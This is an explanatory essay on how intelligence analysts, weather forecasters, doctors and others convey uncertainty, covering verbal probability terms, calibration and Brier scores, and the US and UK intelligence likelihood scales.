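# How professions communicate uncertainty and what AI assistants should borrow from them

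## What is an expert conveying when they say how sure they are?

Communicating uncertainty means telling other people how far they can rely on a claim. A doctor does this by quoting the odds of a side effect, a forecaster by giving the chance of rain, and a lawyer by telling a client whether a case is worth fighting. Some professions have official rules for this, and others have habits of speech. AI assistants now do it too, using hedges such as "I think" or "it may be" when they answer non-experts' questions about medicine, law and many other subjects. *Epistemic misalignment in human AI systems* argues that people and machines represent and communicate uncertainty in incompatible ways. If that is right, someone who knows what a doctor means by "probably" cannot assume that an assistant means the same.

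Even people can understand the same phrase differently. In February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers of the US armed forces, assessed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles on the island and overthrow Fidel Castro. Their memorandum to Secretary of Defense McNamara, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that the memorandum's author, Brigadier General David Gray, expected readers to understand "not too good", and that the chiefs had privately put the probability at about 30%. President Kennedy took the phrase to mean favourable odds and authorised the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed. According to *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019), McNamara recalled taking the phrase as a warning, while the commandant of the Marine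 Corps, David Shoup, said the plan "should have accomplished the mission". These recollections date from after the defeat, and Gray gave his to a historian some fifteen years later, so hindsight may have sharpened them.

Writing "30%" would have cleared up that misunderstanding, but it would not have conveyed the chiefs' doubts about their evidence. They also warned in their memorandum that their view of the exiles' fighting quality rested on "second and third hand reports".

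### Four meanings of "how sure"

Take a car that starts slowly one autumn morning. Its owner asks a mechanic whether the six-year-old battery is failing. (The figures in this example are invented.)

The mechanic might answer with a **likelihood**: "There's an 80% probability that it's failing." Likelihood is the probability that a statement is true or an event will happen.

The owner might then ask where the 80% comes from. The mechanic may have examined the car or only heard about it over the phone. **Confidence in the basis** is how sound and stable the evidence and reasoning behind a likelihood are, and US intelligence guidelines have analysts express it separately from the likelihood. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) uses playing cards to show that the two vary independently. The chance of drawing a black card from a shuffled deck is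 one in two, a diamond one in four, and an ace one in thirteen, but the reasoning behind each figure is equally reliable. The same likelihood can also have a strong or weak basis. An analyst who gives a candidate a 50% chance may have a rigorous study showing that the race is tied, or may know nothing about it. A doctor can likewise call a rare disease "very unlikely" after many tests, or merely because hardly anyone has it.

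It isn't obvious that a listener should care what an expert's probability is based on. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) describes two urns, one with 40% red marbles and one with 80%, and no way to tell which is which. Someone who wins a prize by drawing red has a chance of ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.6. For a single bet, that is worth exactly as much as drawing from an urn known to have 60% red marbles. Yet the economist Daniel Ellsberg showed that many people prefer an urn with a known half-and-half mix of red and black to one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. Taken literally, this preference implies that they think red and black are each less than 50% likely in the unknown urn, even though the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

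Friedman and Zeckhauser argued in 2014 that reporting confidence is useful because people can often wait and learn more before deciding. It is most useful when it describes how far the estimate might move. If a mechanic guesses over the telephone that a car's battery is 80% likely to be dead, a short test could lower that to 5%, so the owner should pay for the test before buying a new battery. If the garage has already tested the battery thoroughly, waiting gains little. In a later paper, Friedman and Zeckhauser add an ethical reason to report confidence, which is that many people think it wrong to impose harm without concrete evidence, however probable the justification. A juror, for example, may feel sure that a defendant is guilty but have only a stereotype as evidence.

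The slow start is evidence, and **strength of evidence** is how far a finding favours one hypothesis over another, whatever anyone believed beforehand. Suppose that 80% of failing batteries start the car slowly and only 20% of sound ones do. A slow start is then four times as probable if the battery is failing as if it is sound, a comparison that forensic scientists call a likelihood ratio. The probability that this battery is failing also depends on how common failure is among batteries of its age. If 500 of 1,000 six-year-old batteries are failing, 400 of those will start the car slowly, along with 100 of the sound ones, so 80% of the slow starters are failing. If only 20 of 1,000 new batteries are failing, 16 of those will start the car slowly, along with 196 of the sound ones, so about 8% of the slow starters are failing. The evidence is equally strong in both cases. A mechanic can therefore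 truthfully call a slow start "a strong sign" of a failing battery, but the owner of a new car would be wrong to take that to mean the battery is probably failing.

Finally the mechanic connects a meter, which reads 12.1 volts, give or take 0.1. This **spread around a measured quantity** is a range of plausible values for a number, not the probability of an event, though it may help in estimating one. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of India's 2014 tiger survey, which put the population between 1,945 and 2,491, with a mean estimate of 2,226. The paper also points out that a survey's range may cover only sampling error, which statisticians can calculate, and leave out errors from inaccurate answers or an unrepresentative sample, which may matter more. A narrow range can therefore rest on poor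 evidence, as when a faulty meter reads 12.1 volts every time.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

Statisticians call uncertainty aleatory when it comes from chance in the world and epistemic when it comes from what the adviser does not know. In a 2024 article in *Scientific American*, the British statistician David Spiegelhalter shows how easily the first turns into the second. He asks people for the probability that a coin will land heads, and they happily say "50–50". He then flips it, peeks, covers it and asks again. Most people hesitate before grudgingly repeating the same figure. The coin has already landed, so the only uncertainty left comes from their not knowing the result, which Spiegelhalter has seen.

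Fox and Ulkumen (2011) trace this double meaning to Blaise Pascal, whose theory of games dealt with outcomes that vary from one play to the next, while his wager concerned whether God exists, which is either true or false. Two schools of statistics still divide along this line. Frequentists treat probability as the long-run frequency of an event, and Bayesians treat it as a degree of belief. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti went further and wrote that "probability does not exist". Costa (2026) reads him as rejecting probability as an objective property of things but keeping it as a description of belief.

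An adviser can leave that dispute open, because the practical question is whether anyone could find out more. A test can largely settle whether the battery is failing today, so the adviser should tell the owner which test to get, what it costs and how much it could change the answer. Whether the car will start on one particular morning in January depends partly on frost and luck. After some point more tests won't help, and the owner is better off knowing the odds and carrying jump leads. Most real forecasts involve both chance and missing knowledge. Roulette is close to pure chance, but van der Bles and colleagues observe that predictions about future risks generally involve a lot of ignorance that further knowledge would reduce. Even in their coin example, the probability of heads rises to about 51% if the coin lay heads-up before the toss, and a coin supplied by a trickster may have two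 heads.

In ordinary speech, according to Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), people tend to say "I am 80% certain" when their uncertainty comes from gaps in their knowledge, and "there's an 80% probability" when it comes from chance. Designers have had less success conveying chance through pictures. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, describes charts that scatter the affected patients at random among the rest instead of grouping them. The available studies found that scattering had no significant effect on how people perceived the risk.

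### Judging a forecaster who gives probabilities

A series of forecasts can be wrong, but a single forecast of 70% hardly can, since it allows for either outcome. **Calibration** is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. About 70% of the claims to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% probability should prove true. **Discrimination** is the ability to give higher probabilities to claims that prove true than to claims that prove false.

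Suppose two mechanics, Ben and Ana, look at the same ten cars and each state the probability that each battery will fail by spring. Seven fail. The last two columns of the table show the squared gap between forecast and outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a survival as 0.

| Car | Ben | Ana | Failed? | Ben's squared gap | Ana's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 100% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.00 |
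| 2 | 70% | 100% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 70% | 100% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 70% | 100% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 70% | 100% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 70% | 40% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 70% | 40% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 70% | 40% | No | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 70% | 40% | No | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 70% | 40% | No | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| **Mean** | | | | **0.21** | **0.12** |

Both are perfectly calibrated on these cars. Ben gave each of the ten batteries a 70% chance of failing, and seven failed. Ana gave five batteries a 100% chance, and all of them failed. She gave the other five 40%, and two failed. But Ben's forecasts don't distinguish one car from another. If the garage has five spare batteries and follows Ana's forecasts, it will replace five of the seven batteries that are going to fail. Following Ben's is no better than picking cars at random, which would replace 3.5 of the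 seven on average.

The mean in the bottom row is the **Brier score**, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst score. For a calibrated forecaster, each group of claims given probability *p* contributes an average of *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all of Ben's cars, 0 for half of Ana's, and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the rest of hers. A calibrated forecaster can improve the score only by giving probabilities closer to 0 or 100% and still being right. If one of the five cars Ana was certain about had survived the winter, it would have scored 1.00 and raised her average from 0.12 to 0.22.

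Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the score because existing systems encouraged forecasters to announce something other than what they believed. Under his score, forecasters do best on average by announcing what they believe. If Ben believes 70% and announces *f*, his expected penalty is 0.7(1 − *f*)² + 0.3*f*², which is smallest when *f* is 0.7. The expected penalty is 0.21 if he announces 70%, 0.25 if he announces 50%, and 0.30 if he announces 100%. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) works through ten real forecasts for occasions on which it rained three times. The forecaster scored 0.19, compared with 0.42 for someone who said 30% every time. Brier's version added the penalties for "rain" and "no rain" together, so halving these scores gives the modern figures of 0.095 and 0.21.

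Brier also published a longer run of 85 forecasts, which shows discrimination without calibration. Rain followed 7% of the forecasts in the lowest band (below 20%) and half of those in the highest (80% and above). The forecaster could tell wet periods from dry ones but badly overstated the chance of rain, so Brier advised adjusting the scale. That only works for someone who can discriminate, so it would not help Ben. It also takes a long record to know which fault a forecaster has. If each of the ten batteries had a 50% chance of failing, seven or more would still fail about one time in six, and Ben would look calibrated by luck.

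### Words, numbers, and words tied to numbers

Experts can express a likelihood in words such as "likely" or "a fair chance", which seem easy to use and honest about how vague the judgment is. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) reports a survey of 442 students in which 65% preferred to give their opinions in words, while 70% preferred to receive other people's in numbers. About a third held both preferences. Respondents said that words are easier and more natural, and that numbers are more precise. An expert who uses words because they are comfortable may therefore be leaving the listener to guess the number.

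Numbers can give experts a common scale and a record that someone can check later. They also require a clearly defined question. Wallsten and Budescu note that a forecaster can sensibly give a 70% chance that the temperature at noon will be above 75°F, but not that it will be "warm". In survey experiments with national security professionals, reported in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found that decision makers who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering information. This is roughly the opposite of what the usual objection predicts, which is that a figure makes a guess look like a measurement. But putting their own judgments into numbers magnified overconfidence among the people producing the estimates, especially those who were poor at the task.

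A probability scale is a published list that gives each approved expression a numerical range, to combine the readability of words with the fixed meaning of numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, defines "likely" as 66–100%. Such a range loses detail, since 67% and 95% are both "likely". Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured the loss using 888,328 forecasts of world events by 1,832 people. When they rounded the percentages to the coarser steps that common verbal expressions allow, including those on official intelligence scales, the forecasts consistently became less accurate. Their test concerns how much information a message can hold. It doesn't measure how much readers take in, which also depends on whether they set aside their own meaning of "likely" for the scale's.

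## What do lay readers take words such as "likely" and "possible" to mean?

Readers bring their own meaning to a word such as "likely". Psychologists usually measure that meaning by asking people what percentage the word stands for. Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, did this with 188 people and 41 words and phrases, and many researchers have repeated the exercise since.

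The average probability that people assign to a given expression is fairly stable across studies. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected averages for 52 expressions from 20 studies. The participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers, and the studies worded their questions differently, but for most expressions the average varied only modestly between studies. *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 and found averages for 35 expressions, ranging from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", with "perhaps" at 50%. For 29 of the 35, the studies differed by more than chance would explain. Those differences could still be small, so this doesn't contradict Mosteller and Youtz, but it is a reason not to treat any pooled average as the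 meaning of a word.

An average also doesn't show how much individuals disagree. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in *CAPphrase* (2026), asked people in an online quiz to put a percentage on each of 19 phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated statistics from the answers of 5,174 people. The table shows nine of the phrases, and its last column excludes the lowest and highest tenths of the answers.

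| Phrase | Average | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 94% | 90–99% |
| Highly likely | 85% | 75–95% |
| Likely | 73% | 60–85% |
| Probable | 71% | 60–85% |
| Realistic possibility | 57% | 25–80% |
| About even | 50% | 50–50% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Unlikely | 19% | 5–30% |
| Highly unlikely | 9% | 1–20% |

Nearly everyone agrees on what "about even" means, and people differ little over "almost certain". They disagree more about the phrases in between. "Realistic possibility" had the widest spread of all 19 phrases, though it has an official British definition of 40–50%, as Kucharski notes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. Most of the people who took the quiz were native English speakers, and many were highly educated, so the general public may disagree more. In YouGov's *How likely is likely?*, a survey of Britons, "likely" averaged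 6.65 out of 10, a little below the quiz's 73%.

Mosteller and Youtz also found that, as a rule of thumb, an expression modified by "very" or by a negation such as "un-" lies about half as far from the end of the scale as the original. In the quiz, "likely" averages 27 points short of 100%, so "very likely" should fall about 14 points short, at 86%. The quiz didn't include "very likely", but "highly likely" came out at 85%. "Unlikely" averages 19%, and "highly unlikely" about half that.

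### Why "possible" divides readers

The averages in Mosteller and Youtz's collection were misleading for "possible", which had distinctly different meanings for different people. This may be because the word has two senses. Strictly speaking, anything with a probability above zero is possible, and a reader who takes the word that way might put it at 5%. In conversation, calling something possible often suggests that it deserves to be taken seriously, and a reader who takes it that way might say 50%. If half of all readers gave each answer, the average would be 27.5%, which none of them meant. When a mechanic says "it's possible that the battery is failing", the owner can't tell whether the mechanic has found signs of a fault or merely hasn't ruled one out.

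Even a single reader can take one term to cover a wide range of probabilities. Wallsten and Budescu describe an experiment in which participants gave the lowest and highest probability that each term could stand for. The typical gap between the two was about 10 percentage points for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible".

Readers also differ over which probabilities a word fits best. In another experiment in that review, people judged how well "unlikely" fitted various probabilities. Two-thirds thought it fitted best at some particular value and less well on either side, presumably because a chance very close to zero calls for a stronger word. A quarter thought it fitted better the closer the probability was to zero. If a surgeon calls a risk of 1 in 200 "unlikely", the second group will find the word apt, while someone in the first may assume the risk is much higher.

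A probability word is easier to interpret alongside others. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, points out that even "possible" makes sense when it appears between "likely" and "unlikely" in a list. Dhami and Wallsten found that people use very different sets of expressions, but that expressions at the same rank in two people's lists have similar meanings. Someone who knew all the expressions a speaker uses could therefore work out roughly what "possible" meant to that speaker, but listeners rarely know this. In an experiment that Wallsten and Budescu report, 20 people used 111 different phrases to describe 11 probabilities.

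### Negative words

Readers tend to place "unlikely" further from 50% than "likely". People who took Kucharski's quiz put "likely" at 73% and "unlikely" at 19%, when symmetry would put it at 27%. Lichtenstein and Newman found a similar gap, with "quite likely" at 79% and "quite unlikely" at 11%. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, saw the same pattern in their 18 expressions, except for those containing the word "chance". So calling rain "unlikely" conveys about an 81% chance of a dry day, which is higher than the 73% conveyed by calling a dry day "likely".

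When "very unlikely" appears in a full sentence, readers may not treat it as the mirror image of "very likely". *Never Say "Not"* (Smithson, Budescu and colleagues, 2011) reanalysed an experiment in which 223 people read sentences from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and estimated the probabilities its authors had in mind. Among readers without a numerical guide, the average best estimate was 81% for "very likely" and 35% for "very unlikely", rather than the 19% that would mirror it. Readers also agreed less about "very unlikely". But some of the sentences were double negatives, such as one calling it very unlikely that heat waves would *not* continue to become more frequent, and Smithson and colleagues acknowledge that these may account for much of the effect. In Kucharski's quiz, where each phrase stood alone, the middle 80% of answers covered 25 percentage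 points for both "likely" and "unlikely". The double negatives may therefore have confused readers more than the word "unlikely" did.

### Which outcome the reader thinks about

Two expressions can convey the same percentage and still lead people to give opposite advice. In an experiment by Teigen and Wibecke Brun, participants read about Marianne, who was considering a new and controversial treatment for migraine. Nearly all of those told there was "some possibility" that it would help said they would advise her to try it, compared with only a third of those told it was "quite uncertain" whether it would help. People take both phrases to mean a chance of about 30–35%. In another group, which was given only a percentage, 58% recommended the treatment.

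Teigen calls this property of an expression its directionality. Positive expressions such as "a chance" lead people to think about the event happening, and negative ones such as "doubtful" lead them to think about it not happening. He tests for it by asking people to explain a forecast. They mention a tennis player's skill when she has "a chance" of winning, but her opponent's skill when it is "uncertain" that she will win. Directionality doesn't depend only on how high the probability is, since "a slight possibility" is positive but expresses a low probability.

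In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 participants to see what readers infer from such phrases besides a probability. In one, 481 UK residents took "unlikely" to mean a 24% chance on average and "a small possibility" to mean 19%. When asked to pick a reason for a forecast, 97% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why the event might not happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility". The participants also imagined a scientist speaking in a round-table discussion. When the scientist called a temperature rise "unlikely", 48% thought the others on the panel had a different view, compared with 22% when the scientist spoke of "a small possibility".

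Readers who detect doubt in a negative phrase such as "not certain" have often understood the speaker correctly. Speakers tend to choose negative expressions when correcting someone who was too confident. According to Teigen, they also describe a probability that has risen from 30% to 60% as "probable" and one that has fallen from 90% to 60% as "not certain". Inferring doubt is a mistake when an organisation's rules require the negative word, as the IPCC's do for low probabilities, because the author did not choose it.

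It is less clear how much this changes behaviour. Juanchich and colleagues cite an earlier study in which players of a computer game were less inclined to evacuate when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they read that it had "a small probability". But in another of their own experiments, with 802 people, the wording of a forecast of 3°C of warming made no difference to how concerned readers were. It did affect how many climate scientists out of 100 they thought would agree with the forecast: 42 for "unlikely", 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for a probability of 10–33%. Readers therefore treated the numerical version much like "a small probability".

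### Common events, serious events and prior beliefs

People give the same word a higher number when it describes something common. Wallsten and Budescu report an experiment with weather forecasters, whose own rules reserved "chance" for rain probabilities of 30% to 50%. On average, the forecasters took "chance" to mean 39% when it described a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, and 18% when it described life-threatening effects from a flu shot. People also put a higher number on "probable" snow in the North Carolina mountains in December than in October.

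It is sensible for readers to interpret a vague word using what they know about how common an event is. If "chance" could mean anything from 10% to 50%, knowing that bad reactions to flu shots are rare helps narrow it down. But a nurse who says "there's a chance of a bad reaction" has probably already allowed for that, so a listener who lowers the figure because such reactions are rare counts their rarity twice.

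People seem to read higher probabilities into the same phrases when the consequences are worse. Weber and Hilton (1990) found this effect using medical scenarios, but it is hard to isolate because serious illnesses are generally rarer than mild ones. A 1991 study of cancer patients did not find the effect. The patients interpreted words about the side effects of a blood transfusion in much the same way whether the side effect was illness or death.

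In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert attribute the effect to politeness. A doctor who believes a tumour is probably malignant may say it is "possibly" malignant to soften the news. Patients expect such tact, and expect more of it the worse the news is, so they take "possibly" to mean something more likely. Teigen reports that patients often recognise these understatements correctly. But they are misled if they adjust a "possibly" that the doctor meant literally, or take a tactful one literally.

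People can also read the same expression as a higher probability when it describes a good outcome. In a French study of 24 expressions, people gave higher figures when a prediction was about a child passing a test than when it was about the child failing. That might reflect optimism, or just an assumption that most children pass.

Readers' opinions also affect how they interpret these words. In the experiment with IPCC sentences, people who were convinced of climate change tended to put higher numbers on words that described its effects. Juanchich and colleagues found that the effect of choosing "unlikely" or "a small probability" also depended on prior beliefs. In a temperature forecast, the wording clearly affected how much participants thought scientists agreed when the warming was less than they expected, but had no significant effect when it was more.

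Listeners tend to interpret a probability word as closer to 50% than the speaker intended, whatever the subject. Two studies in Wallsten and Budescu's review found this by comparing the people who chose the words with those who received them. People also disagree more about most expressions in a specific context than about the same expressions alone, perhaps because they understand the context differently. They may therefore disagree more in real conversations than the spreads in Kucharski's table suggest.

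### Speakers prefer words and listeners prefer numbers

The 442 students surveyed mostly preferred to give opinions in words and receive them in numbers, which confirmed an earlier experiment by Erev and Cohen (1990). Sports writers and sportscasters forecast events in basketball games, such as whether one player would outscore another, in both words and numbers. Students then ranked gambles on those events, knowing only the forecasts and the prizes. The forecasters preferred to give their opinions in words, and most of the students preferred to receive numbers. Nearly half of the students wanted to give their own opinions in words but receive other people's in numbers. The opposite combination hardly ever occurs. Physicians also prefer to speak in words, while patients prefer to receive numbers.

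People tend to prefer giving probabilities in words but receiving them in numbers, which psychologists call the communication preference paradox. A fairly simple explanation is that speakers know what they mean by "likely", while listeners know that other people use the word differently. Speakers may also prefer words because they are harder to check against the outcome. Teigen notes, however, that people care less about getting numbers when the probabilities are not known precisely. Juanchich and Sirota (2020) concluded in *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* that earlier research, which used a range of methods, had given no clear answer about which format speakers prefer.

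Students in Erev and Cohen's experiment chose gambles with about the same expected winnings whether the probabilities were given in words or numbers. In a more artificial experiment, in which people bid for gambles on spinning wheels, they won 1.2% more and lost 4.7% less with numerical probabilities. Wallsten and Budescu find such small differences puzzling, given how much people disagree about what the words mean. Part of their explanation is that readers must settle on a single value before acting, and on average that value is close to the right one. Individual decisions still varied somewhat more with words. These errors may cancel out over a hundred small bets, but a patient deciding about one operation can't rely on that.

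The format also changed what people paid attention to. In a study by Gonzalez-Vallejo and colleagues, participants ranked gambles in which the larger prizes had the smaller chances of winning. Their rankings followed the chances when the probabilities were given as numbers, but followed the prizes when the probabilities were given in words. People seem to give a vague probability less weight when it appears beside a precise sum of money, which matters when someone has to compare a "small risk" with a definite price.

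### The case for words

Teigen argues that words shouldn't be treated as poor substitutes for numbers, because they convey things that a percentage leaves out. The most useful of these may be advice. Marianne's friends disagreed about what to recommend when they had only a percentage, but nearly all of them agreed when they were told there was "some possibility". *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment in which words conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers did the reverse.

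Words also show that an estimate is rough, whereas "70%" can make a doctor's guess about flu look like a calculation. Budescu and Wallsten have proposed that a statement should be as precise as the knowledge behind it. By that principle, a speaker with only a rough idea should use a word or a range such as "between 60% and 80%".

Speakers also hedge out of tact, to raise an unwelcome subject gently and leave room for other views. Montaigne praised expressions such as "perhaps" and "I think" for this reason. Vagueness may even benefit a group. Erev, Wallsten and Neal (1991) argued that people act on a vague message in different ways, which makes it more likely that at least some of them succeed, and their experiment supported the idea.

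The drawback of these advantages is that a speaker can make a recommendation without meaning to. Telling someone that a treatment is "quite uncertain" to work implies a recommendation that the speaker may not have intended. This is awkward for professionals who are supposed to leave the decision to the client. Teigen doubts that perfectly neutral wording exists, since even a percentage has to be attached to one outcome or the other. He suggests giving both sides at once, as in "likely, but far from certain".

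### What a number per word leaves out

Most of the figures above come from asking people to translate words into numbers, but people don't always use the words as their translations imply. Teigen and his colleagues have shown this by telling participants that a test of 100 batteries found lifetimes between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, and asking them to complete sentences such as "It is possible that a battery will last … hours". Most choose 3.5 hours, even when only 5% to 10% of the batteries lasted that long. In some translation studies, by contrast, people put the probability of an "entirely possible" event at around 50%. For a "likely" lifetime people choose 2.5 hours, in the middle of the range, although the probability of that exact lifetime may be far below one half.

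"Unlikely" shows the largest gap between the probability people assign to a word and the outcomes they use it to describe. If scientists expect the sea to rise by 50 to 90 cm, people give 1 metre, which is outside that range, as an example of an improbable rise. Readers who put "unlikely" at 19% in a quiz may therefore take it to mean close to impossible in a sea-level forecast.

The numbers people assign to these words are rough. More than half of the answers in Kucharski's quiz were multiples of 10, and one person in five rounded every answer. An answer of 50% is especially hard to interpret. Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues point out in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* (2000) that people may write "50" to mean "it's fifty-fifty", without intending a probability of 50%. Some respondents who put "possible" at 50% may have meant that they had no idea.

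The choice of participants is another weakness. Of the 21 studies that Vogel and colleagues pooled, 11 used students and only one used patients. Half presented the words in a neutral context, which removes the influence of how common or serious the event is.

Readers can misunderstand numbers too, depending partly on their numeracy, the ability to understand and work with numbers. Most people handle simple proportions well. When researchers showed people a gambling wheel and asked for the probability that it would stop at a chosen sector, 97% correctly gave the sector's share of the wheel. Only 57% gave that share when asked how certain they were that it would stop there.

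A percentage attached to a range is harder to interpret. A prediction that a road will take two to five years to build is more likely to be right than a prediction of three to four years, because the wider range includes the narrower one. Løhre and Teigen (2017) found that some participants understood this, but that less numerate people associated narrow ranges with high probabilities. Such readers may think an estimate is probably right when its range is too narrow. People who make estimates for a living can also neglect the connection between the width of a range and its probability. Software developers who were asked how long various tasks would take gave equally wide ranges whether the request was for 50%, 75% or 90% confidence.

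## How do intelligence analysts state likelihood and confidence?

Intelligence agencies have written rules for words such as "likely", and the rules go back to a misunderstanding about Yugoslavia. In March 1951 a US National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' joint report to the government, called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

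Kent then asked the other board members the same question, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. They had reviewed and approved the sentence together without agreeing on what it meant. The estimate was the board's 29th, and Kent wondered whether they had been agreeing only on wording for five months.

Kent tells this story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), an essay for the CIA's internal journal. David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey in the same issue, found that people still disagreed about what "serious possibility" meant. Only 49% of analysts and 55% of policy staff gave a probability within 10 percentage points of their group's most common answer.

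Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to define eleven phrases by giving each a number, but their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They started again, choosing the numbers first, and kept five levels, each with an approximate margin in percentage points: "almost certain" (93% ± 6), "probable" (75% ± 12), "chances about even" (50% ± 10), "probably not" (30% ± 10), and "almost certainly not" (7% ± 5).

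The scale left out "possible." Kent pointed out that any horse in a ten-horse race could possibly win, even one with three legs. He wanted analysts to save the word for important events whose odds they could not estimate, so that readers would know to prepare for them. He also wanted analysts to use it without modifiers, because a phrase like "serious possibility" hints at odds without giving them.

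Kent called his opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". One poet accused him of using artificial definitions to give language a bogus precision. Kent conceded that many readers are poets too, and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. Synonyms also caused trouble. His office treated "we believe" as equivalent to "probable", so a literal reader of "we believe it is likely" would multiply 75% by 75% and get 56%. Kent thought "likely" alone should express the odds. He eventually gave up on an official vocabulary and pestered his colleagues about their wording instead.

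### The percentages of 1976

By the 1970s, Pentagon officials were complaining about unqualified conclusions and vague phrases such as "it is believed". General Samuel Wilson, who took over the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in 1976, thought that if the weatherman could use numbers, analysts could be more precise too. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes a trial the agency began in January 1976. In some reports, analysts added a percentage for the probability that a judgment was right and a letter (A, B or C) for their confidence in the sources.

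The DIA then asked 750 readers what they thought, and 128 replied. Most of them favoured the percentages, but few liked the letters. Those who didn't reply may have been less keen. From July the agency gave a percentage for every major judgment in one of its main series of reports and dropped the letters.

The percentages lasted until at least August 1977 and probably for about two more years. Marchio thinks a main reason they ended was that the officials who had pushed for them left. Demand was also weak. Researchers who interviewed 97 producers and users of intelligence found little concern about words such as "probably", even though people knew that readers understood them differently. Some of the analysts involved had warned that a percentage could make a hunch look more precise than it was. One of them, Don Mathis, later blamed poor training and the agency's failure to keep track of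 which judgments came true.

Interest revived after a 2002 estimate wrongly said Iraq had active chemical and biological weapons programmes. The rules that eventually followed kept a rating for confidence and expressed likelihood in words, nearly the opposite of what the DIA's readers had asked for.

### The American and British scales

US analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Under the directive, an analyst who states a likelihood must use one of two sets of seven terms. British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, which appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

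| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to below 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
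| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to below 100% |

The American ranges share endpoints, so an analyst can call a 20% chance either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The ranges in the British Yardstick are separated by gaps of about five points. The gaps keep neighbouring terms distinct, but an analyst whose estimate is 37% or 52% has to change it to fit a term. The Yardstick also has no term for an even chance.

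The two countries' scales differ most on "unlikely", which covers 25 percentage points in the United States and about 10 in Britain. "Realistic possibility" has no American counterpart and breaks Kent's rule against modifying "possible". Its meaning has also changed. *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) gives an earlier scale from Britain's Defence Intelligence, on which the phrase covered 25% to 50%. Someone reading an old report therefore needs to know which scale its writer used.

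### Why confidence gets its own sentence

Both systems separate the likelihood of an event from confidence in the basis for that likelihood. A minister deciding whether to act or wait needs to know how far the estimate might move, and according to the British guidance, confidence can indicate this.

Stating likelihood and confidence in the same sentence can confuse readers. "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" could mean that the analyst thinks an attack is likely but has thin evidence, or that the analyst doubts an attack will happen. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" combines "high" with "unlikely", and a hurried reader may remember only one of them.

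According to a 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, which ODNI released in 2024, senior readers complained about reports that mixed likelihood with confidence. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told the writers of the President's Daily Brief to put them in separate statements. The 2015 directive made this a general rule, under which analysts "must not" combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

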